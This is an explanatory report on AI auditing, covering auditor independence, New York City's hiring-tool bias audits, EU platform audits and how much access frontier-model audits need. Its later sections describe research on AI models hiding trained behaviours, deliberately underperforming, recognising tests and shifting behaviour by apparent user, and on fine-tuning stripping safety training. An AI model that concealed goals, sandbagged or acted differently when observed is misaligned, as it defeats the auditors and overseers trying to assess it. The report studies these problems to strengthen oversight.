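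Accenture does have a reputation to protect, and it would suffer if it recommended an unsafe product to its clients. Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. Accenture also doesn't depend only on Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. But these are mainly reasons to expect competent work, and Arthur Andersen also had expertise and a reputation to protect.

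A common test of an auditor's independence is the share of its fees that comes from one client. In other fields, an auditor may face restrictions when that share exceeds 10 or 15 per cent in a year. An evaluator that worked only for frontier AI companies would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suspect that the limit may have to be higher for AI because there are so few frontier developers. A huge consultancy such as Accenture would easily meet the limit, but it is likely to have other business with AI companies. A limit on fees would therefore need to be combined with limits on those other ties, or it would favour the firms with the most complicated conflicts of interest.

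### Colleagues, spouses and shared beliefs

METR refuses fees but has still faced complaints about its independence. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

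The order of events helps METR's case. But a conflict can begin while someone is still being considered for a post, so disclosure rules should cover that period too. None of this shows that the investigators changed a finding, but it gives readers a reason to want the connection disclosed alongside the report.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, since someone who has trained a model may know which records to request and which explanations make no sense. An evaluation organization that excluded everyone with a former colleague at an AI company might have nobody left who could do the work.

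Financial auditing deals with such moves partly through *cooling-off periods*, during which people who leave a company may not audit it, or people who leave an auditor may not join a company they audited. Brundage and colleagues want both kinds. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI soon may be as reluctant to offend it as one who recently worked there.

A long cooling-off period for former employees could exclude much of this small field. One proposed compromise would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. The lead auditor would hold no direct shares in the auditee, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. Former employees often hold shares they can't quickly sell, because many frontier AI companies are private. The lead auditor might also have to sign the findings personally, which would make it harder to use an independent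 person as a figurehead while former insiders made the decisions.

This compromise suits the current shortage of evaluators, but it should become stricter as the field grows. If METR's new donations and the promised billions pay to train many more evaluators, it will be harder to argue that an audit needs someone who left the audited company last month. States that license auditors could set the waiting period and review it every few years.

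Shared beliefs are harder to regulate. Critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some work for AI companies, and others evaluate or fund work on AI safety.

Such ties could lead evaluators to trust a company too readily because its staff share their values, or to see danger too readily because they already expect disaster. Evaluators may also agree with the company about which risks are worth testing and neglect the rest, a kind of capture that disclosing fees would not reveal. But membership of a movement is poor evidence of whether a particular finding is right, and a cooling-off period can't change what someone believes. It would help more to have teams with different outlooks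 test the same model and choose some of their questions separately.

Evaluators from outside this community have other interests. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, for example, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. A rival company would have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, but it could profit from a damaging report and from any trade secrets it saw during the review.

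## 2023 to 2025: the first audits required by law

Most respondents to the 2021 survey wanted the law to require AI audits. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It bans employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, revised them twice after public comments, and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

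### What the New York law requires

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law requires an audit if an employer relies on a program's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer combines a program's score with an interview and a work sample. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 40 per cent and the other two for 30 per cent each, but not if the same score counts for 30 per cent and the others for 35 per cent each.

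The auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". People who helped develop, distribute or use the tool may not audit it, nor may anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. The rules require no qualifications, and the client can still choose and pay the auditor.

The auditor must calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 20 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. This is below the four-fifths mark, so a federal regulator might treat it as a sign of discrimination. But New York sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool.

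The pymetrics audit had left out combined groups such as Black women, so requiring audits to include them was an improvement. But some of these groups are tiny. In one of DCWP's own examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 215 of 412 white men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. DCWP therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they publish the group's selection rate and number of applicants.

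Employers must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of their website. They must also tell applicants about the tool at least 10 business days before using it and explain how to request an alternative, though they don't have to offer one. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications in a year, told DCWP that waiting 10 business days would worsen staff shortages.

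### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio of 0.67 doesn't show why fewer women passed or whether the program picks good employees. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't require figures on how human recruiters treat the same groups. An applicant who sees a poor ratio therefore can't tell whether a human recruiter would be fairer.

For tools that give scores, the ratio can also fail to reflect who gets interviewed. DCWP's rules base it on how often members of each group score above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving a perfect impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the interview rates are 16 and 4 per cent, a ratio of 0.25 that would not appear in the published audit.

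Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and auditors must leave them out of the calculation. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated how much these exclusions could change the results. The earlier example of 200 men and 200 women could also have included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women who failed, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 250, or 16 per cent, and their ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 were women who passed, their rate would be 36 per cent, 1.2 times the men's.

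Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group. They thought this case unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28 per cent could have been below 0.8. A ratio just above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence if many applicants are missing from the data.

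### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

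This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, or decided that their software didn't count. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or posted the report where no student found it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that it broke the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-wage work.

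The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. But auditors in a companion study said that many, perhaps most, hiring tools fail that test, and several of them had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

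Employers had a good reason to hide such results. A published ratio of 0.67 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the city offered employers no protection from such suits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for one violation at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case could cost much more. They could not prove that employers withheld bad audits, but the incentive, the auditors' accounts and the deleted report all suggest that some did.

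Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later assembled a larger collection. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, including reports from about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Of these audits, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios. If 3 per cent of all ratios were below 0.8 and each audit had 20 independent ones, about 46 per cent of audits would include at least one low ratio. The larger collection shows that some employers publish unflattering figures, but not how many others keep theirs private.

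### Different answers from the same formula

DCWP's definition divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1. But 54 per cent of the audits had a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The data auditors used varied even more. They are supposed to use records of real applicants, but may use test data if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats applicants.

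An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies if it contributes its own records or has never used the tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to share some underlying results. Pooling makes sense for small employers, but readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

For the companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviews help explain why the data were poor. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records, and some vendors resisted handing them over. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the law prohibits this. One client had no data on gender and assumed that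 half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is.

An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules allow auditors to exclude historical data, such as data from particular time periods, if they disclose the exclusion. Disclosure helps a careful reader notice a suspicious choice, but the reader can't tell whether it changed the result without the excluded data.

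The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as an auditor. Some thought an auditor could advise clients on reducing bias, while others thought this would compromise the auditor's independence. Two of the latter group sold such advice, which they said paid better than the audits, and therefore refused to call themselves auditors. Interviewees reported that some employers had used another department of their own company as the independent auditor, which seems to conflict with DCWP's ban on auditors who work for the employer.

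### What the city checked

In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. In one case, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

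DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's office examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits and conducted the HireVue audits with matching results, so the firm gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

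The 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits, so the Comptroller found these problems among employers that had made some effort to comply.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But its complaint line barely worked, so it couldn't infer much from a lack of complaints. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better review of audits and closer monitoring of the yearly deadline. It declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

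### Did the narrow metric help?

New York City defined the calculation narrowly but left open the auditor's qualifications and much of the choice of data. This gave some support to both Liz O'Sullivan, who had wanted the law to define an audit, and Cathy O'Neil, who had feared a narrow definition.

The best argument for a narrow metric is that it makes audits practical. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a table of applicants without seeing the vendor's code. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their audit firm, Eticas, built to streamline the work. A fixed formula also lets outsiders check an auditor's results. Gerchick and colleagues could spot the ratios above 1 only because everyone was supposed to use the same formula.

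Defenders of the law can also point to changes inside companies. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to document their systems and discuss how they used AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools the law covers for jobs in New York. An interviewee compared the law to the first pancake in a batch, which usually turns out badly, but said that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better".

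Critics reply that auditors can easily calculate a number and still learn little about discrimination. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that a mathematical measure of bias is not enough and proposes auditing against broader criteria. Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to examine who in the company reviews the results and what they do about them. A narrow calculation could also be mistaken for proof that a system is unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases".

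The critics are right about the median rule and the missing applicants, but a better metric would fix both. Auditors could use the cut-off the employer actually applies and report selection rates for people of unknown race or sex. The larger failures had little to do with the metric. Employers could decide that the law didn't cover them, they risked a lawsuit if they published bad results, and the city rarely checked. CDT concluded in September 2026 that the law's scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A more thorough audit would have faced the same problems and might have given employers even more reason to keep the results private.

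### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union relied much more on auditors' judgement. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, including the algorithms that choose what users see. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the company complies with all its duties under the Act. In accounting, reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and it takes more work than "limited" assurance. Auditors of frontier AI later borrowed the idea of assurance levels.

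| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers using covered hiring tools | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Main question | How do selection rates differ by sex and race? | Did the company meet its duties under the Act? |
| Auditor's conclusion | A table of rates and ratios | "Positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" |
| After a bad result | The employer must publish it but can keep using the tool | The auditor must recommend remedies and a deadline |

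Article 37 of the DSA, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), sets out what the European reports must contain. The European audits also used different auditors from the New York ones. In the first European round, in 2024, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. When Groves and colleagues did their interviews, small specialists were doing most of the New York audits, and the management consultancies that offered DSA audits were not doing them.

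According to *Addressing the regulatory gap*, the European Commission's draft rules directed auditors to consider three risks. *Inherent risk* is the chance that a company would break a duty if it had no internal checks. *Control risk* is the chance that its checks would miss the breach, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Financial auditors often multiply the three to explain their approach. If an auditor puts them at 50, 40 and 25 per cent, the chance of an undetected breach is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. If the control risk turns out to be 80 per cent because the internal checks are weak, the auditor must test enough to halve the detection risk and bring the chance of an undetected breach back to 5 per cent.

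This directs an auditor's effort to where a company's own checks are poor, which New York's formula can't do. But all three percentages are estimates, so if the auditor trusts the company's internal checks too much, the final figure will be falsely reassuring.

### Vague duties and missing tests

Some duties under the DSA are easy to test. For example, a very large platform must offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. An auditor could create two accounts with different interests, select that option on both, and compare the feeds. This is the sock puppet method used in the uninvited audits of the 2010s.

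Other duties are much vaguer. Platforms must take reasonable and effective measures against "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. An auditor can confirm that a platform held meetings about elections and wrote a policy, but this doesn't establish that the policy worked. If the auditor judges success by a target the platform chose, the platform has in effect set the standard for its own audit. *Auditing Recommender Systems* proposed breaking the risks down into specific scenarios. An auditor might ask, for example, whether the feed shows new users more false claims about voting after they watch a video that makes one.

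Even a specific question can be hard to answer by sampling. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) examines how auditors could combine samples of content with a legal analysis of each item. Suppose one post in 10,000 is illegal. A random sample of 1,000 posts would probably contain none, so finding nothing would prove little. The auditor could instead search for posts that users had reported, but that sample can't show how common illegal posts are on the platform.

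*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studied the 2024 audit reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including how they handled the duty to offer a feed without profiling. It argues for strengthening DSA audits with algorithmic auditing, which tests how a platform's algorithms behave. The study covers only the first round, so it can't show whether auditors have since become stricter. It also relies on the non-confidential versions of the reports, which may leave out some of the auditors' evidence.

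*Addressing the regulatory gap* argues that civil society groups should also take part in the EU's audit system. They could investigate questions that a firm paid by the platform might avoid. The DSA separately gives researchers a route to platform data. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, by contrast, the regulator, Ofcom, can call for a report by a "skilled person" when it suspects that a company has broken the rules. Such a report starts from the regulator's question, so it may be more useful for enforcement than a yearly review of everything.

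### Fixed numbers or judgement

Under New York's law, outsiders could recalculate the published ratios and expose mistakes, but a correct ratio often measured the wrong thing. The EU's law lets auditors ask whether a company's safeguards work, but two competent auditors might reach different opinions, and readers can't check a "positive" opinion by recalculating it. Checking is even harder when a platform removes the reasoning from the public report.

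Fixed tests make most sense where people agree on what to measure and a company can't easily improve the number without improving its conduct. The feed without profiling is a good candidate, and the EU could require every platform's auditor to run the same test on it. Nobody has an equally good measure of harm to elections, so auditors have to use judgement there and should publish the evidence and assumptions behind their opinions. Gerchick and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors of hiring tools still calculate standard figures but also reach an overall conclusion under published guidelines. Lawmakers writing audit rules for frontier AI developers in 2026 had fewer agreed measures to choose from, which left more to the auditor's judgement.

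## 2024 onward: how much access an audit needs and what tests can show

New York's auditors could calculate their ratios from a table of job applicants. An auditor who has to judge whether a frontier model deceives its users or can plan a cyberattack needs more information, and since 2024 auditors and developers have argued about how much more. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs is not enough.

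### What each kind of access can reveal

Black-box access is enough to prove that a fault exists. For example, one transcript can show that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. Tests that don't find a fault are much weaker evidence that it is absent, because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter.

An auditor with black-box access also has to test the model and its filters together. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters a great deal if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

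White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more systematically. The auditor can use the model's weights to calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then adjust the input step by step towards a failure. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both private models, were found by searching an openly available model this way. This supports their view that white-box search is powerful, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes get the benefit without the developer's permission.

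An auditor with white-box access can also look for information inside the model. Suppose the auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Comparing its answers to conservative and liberal users requires only black-box access, but the auditor may miss the topics on which the answers differ. White-box access also lets the auditor train a *probe*, a small program, to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the probe fails, the model may not represent the user's politics, in which case it can't tailor its answers to them. Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than a large number of similar answers, but acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. A poorly designed or trained probe can fail even when the model does represent the user's politics.

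*Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model a little further, can reveal abilities that the developer trained it not to show. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore learn what someone who stole the model could get it to do.

Some problems are easier to find in training data and company records than in the model itself. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that others had overlooked. A company's internal test results help an auditor choose tests that the company hasn't already run, and its documents can show whether it knew about a fault and how it responded.

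Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, doubts that documents are much use by themselves. He told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing, because the auditors can't get anything done. In his view, they mainly need access to people. He is exaggerating, but an engineer can tell an auditor in five minutes which documents to read.

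### Theft, secrecy and staff time

Developers have resisted deeper access for years. When Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

The more serious objections concern theft and secrecy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe several ways access could go wrong. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out the model's size and design. One who studies its safety filters learns how to get past them. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack.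 Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Most proposals keep the weights on the developer's own servers. In one version, the auditor submits a program that inspects or modifies the model, then receives the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In another, the auditor develops tests on a mock model with mock data, and the developer runs them on the real model and data. Neither arrangement fully protects the weights, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some results that look harmless. Someone would also have to rule on requests that a developer refuses.

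Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. The companies' 2026 pilots with embedded evaluators extended the same principle. Contracts can forbid disclosure, temporary accounts can limit what auditors see, and activity logs can record what they do. Cryptographic methods might one day let auditors check a model without seeing anything secret, but Charnock and colleagues say these methods are still too inefficient and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

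Giving auditors deep access does risk leaks, but developers already accept a similar risk with their staff. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. They also suspect that developers favor secrecy partly because deep access could expose weak performance or careless risk management, and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. Helping companies avoid those consequences does not serve the public.

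Another fair objection is that access takes up engineers' time. They have to set it up, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison, which would reduce the work but not eliminate it.

Companies save staff time by keeping evaluations short, but this limits how much evaluators can do. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat time as a form of access, along with access to the model and information about it, and combine all three into levels. The lowest level offers black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability. The highest offers white-box access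 and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They think these levels match the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which doesn't define the word.

A shared scale makes reports easier to compare. But it ties access to the model's risk, when the right amount of access also depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

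### When more data can replace deeper access

In November 2026 Goyal, Cen and Ho directly measured how much access an audit needs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Their "auditor" is a probe trained to answer one audit question. They vary how deeply the probe can access the audited model, the number of queries and the probe's size, then score every combination. Contour lines on a chart join the combinations that score equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries lies on the same line as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

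They tried this on three tasks:

| Audit question | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer return the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models | Access to one internal layer |

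The first task resembles a New York bias audit. Across the settings that Goyal and colleagues report, a larger probe reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see with black-box access.

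In the second task, a dishonest developer replaces the model's response with its response to a similar input that gets the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues score the probe by the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it got, because a plausible false answer looks just like a true one. On average, access to the raw number behind the prediction raised the score by 0.08, the last internal layer by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05.

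The third task used language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The table shows the average score for telling lies from honest replies.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. These are averages, and results differed by model. With the text alone, the score was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the missing layers.

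Goyal and colleagues then tried the lie detectors on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and some probes did no better than guessing. More data often lowered the scores, and deeper access also lowered them for one kind of lie, perhaps because the probes had learned the quirks of their training examples. An auditor who reports 99 per cent success on the kinds of lies used in training may therefore know little about how well the method works on other kinds.

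The study is good evidence against a single access rule for every audit. An auditor calculating selection rates should ask for more records before asking for the weights, while one who suspects the company of faking its answers needs access to the model's internals. But the study doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because it tested access to activations but not fine-tuning, training data or company documents, which they also value. The classifiers in the first two tasks were also tiny, with five inputs each, and "compute" meant the size of the probe, not the resources needed to run a frontier model through long tests.

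Access also helps only if the auditor can use it. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58.0 per cent with the best black-box tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. No white-box tool did as well, and one cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The agent sometimes neglected its tools or couldn't separate useful evidence from noise.

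A more skilled investigator might have done better with the same tools. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. Even the best "black-box" tools in AuditBench needed more than a chat window, because they bypassed the usual conversation format. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, UK AISI researchers and others looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Deeper access helped, but they still misclassified most of the models.

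### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and the model passes them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing all 3,000 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this bound.

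A failure rate of 0.1 per cent still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. That may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy translations, but not if they are usable instructions for making a weapon. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

Even this bound depends on assumptions that often fail in AI tests. The 3,000 tests might be 100 scenarios, each reworded 30 times. If all the versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the auditor has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent. The grader might also miss failures. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent.

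The tests also have to resemble real use. The bound describes the average user, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that, without extra assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. White-box search is better for looking for the worst case, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

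### Models that can recognise a test

Even a realistic test can mislead an auditor if the model can tell it apart from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. This ability was already clear when Fortune (2025) quoted Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply to safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI and LASR Labs have since measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, they collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and asked each model which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The researchers prompted the models to consider the question, so the scores don't show how often a model considers it unprompted, or whether doing so changes what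 it does.

Other evidence suggests that models do distinguish tests from real use without being prompted to. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a report of internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a common coding benchmark and under 1 per cent of real conversations that Claude users had agreed to share.

How recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is less clear. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier experiments found effects that varied in size and direction from model to model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct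 matches its developer's intentions, because the model appeared to recognise the test. That was probably the right decision, because a favourable report would have implied that the evaluator knew how the model would behave outside the test, which it did not.

In *User awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied a related ability, *user awareness*. They kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model the email address on the user's account, and created 280 identities, 70 in each of four groups: famous people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, famous people from other fields, and members of the public. Under each identity, they gave Claude about 100 questions of each of four kinds: predicting its own conduct in a dilemma,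 estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer, and responding to a request that might be harmful.

Claude's behavior changed little on average when the user appeared to be a famous person in AI. Its stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by 1.4 percentage points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. Some individuals made a much larger difference. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, that confidence fell by 5 points and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to do so when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues stress that this reflects the model's training and is not evidence about the people themselves.

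They repeated part of the study on 24 models from six families, using Askell's name. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and significantly in the statistical sense in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, did so in 64 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3 per cent, though their behaviour still shifted. An auditor who reads the reasoning for signs of recognition would now miss most of these cases.

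The study mostly measured what models predicted about themselves and how they graded or answered fixed prompts, not how they carried out long tasks. Zhong and colleagues also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped some that hadn't, typically ones with clear-cut answers. The average shifts are too small to overturn a typical test result. But unknown people at AI organisations also produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an auditor who logs in with a work address may see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees. Auditors could easily check for this by running a sample of their tests from ordinary accounts.

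Auditors with deeper access can also test a model while adjusting its activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An auditor with black-box access can't do this, so evaluation awareness strengthens the case for white-box access. Nobody has shown that the method works reliably on a model that learned to behave differently in tests without being deliberately trained to.

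### Should auditors sample real use?

Because of evaluation awareness, Chiodo wants auditors to stop relying on tests alone. He told Krywko that they must find a way to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". An auditor might examine a random selection of real conversations, with names and private details removed. Because these conversations come from actual use, they have the right mixture of users and requests, and there is no test for the model to recognise.

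Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, is not convinced. He told Krywko that sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Before a release, there are no real conversations to sample. Afterwards, a random sample contains mostly ordinary requests, so it may miss a rare but catastrophic one. By the same arithmetic as for tests, 3,000 harmless conversations can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

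The two methods serve different purposes. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Chiodo's proposal is a form of monitoring, and it should not replace tests of a capability that nobody has yet misused. But Steinhardt's objection doesn't solve the original problem, and he concedes that the field doesn't know how to.

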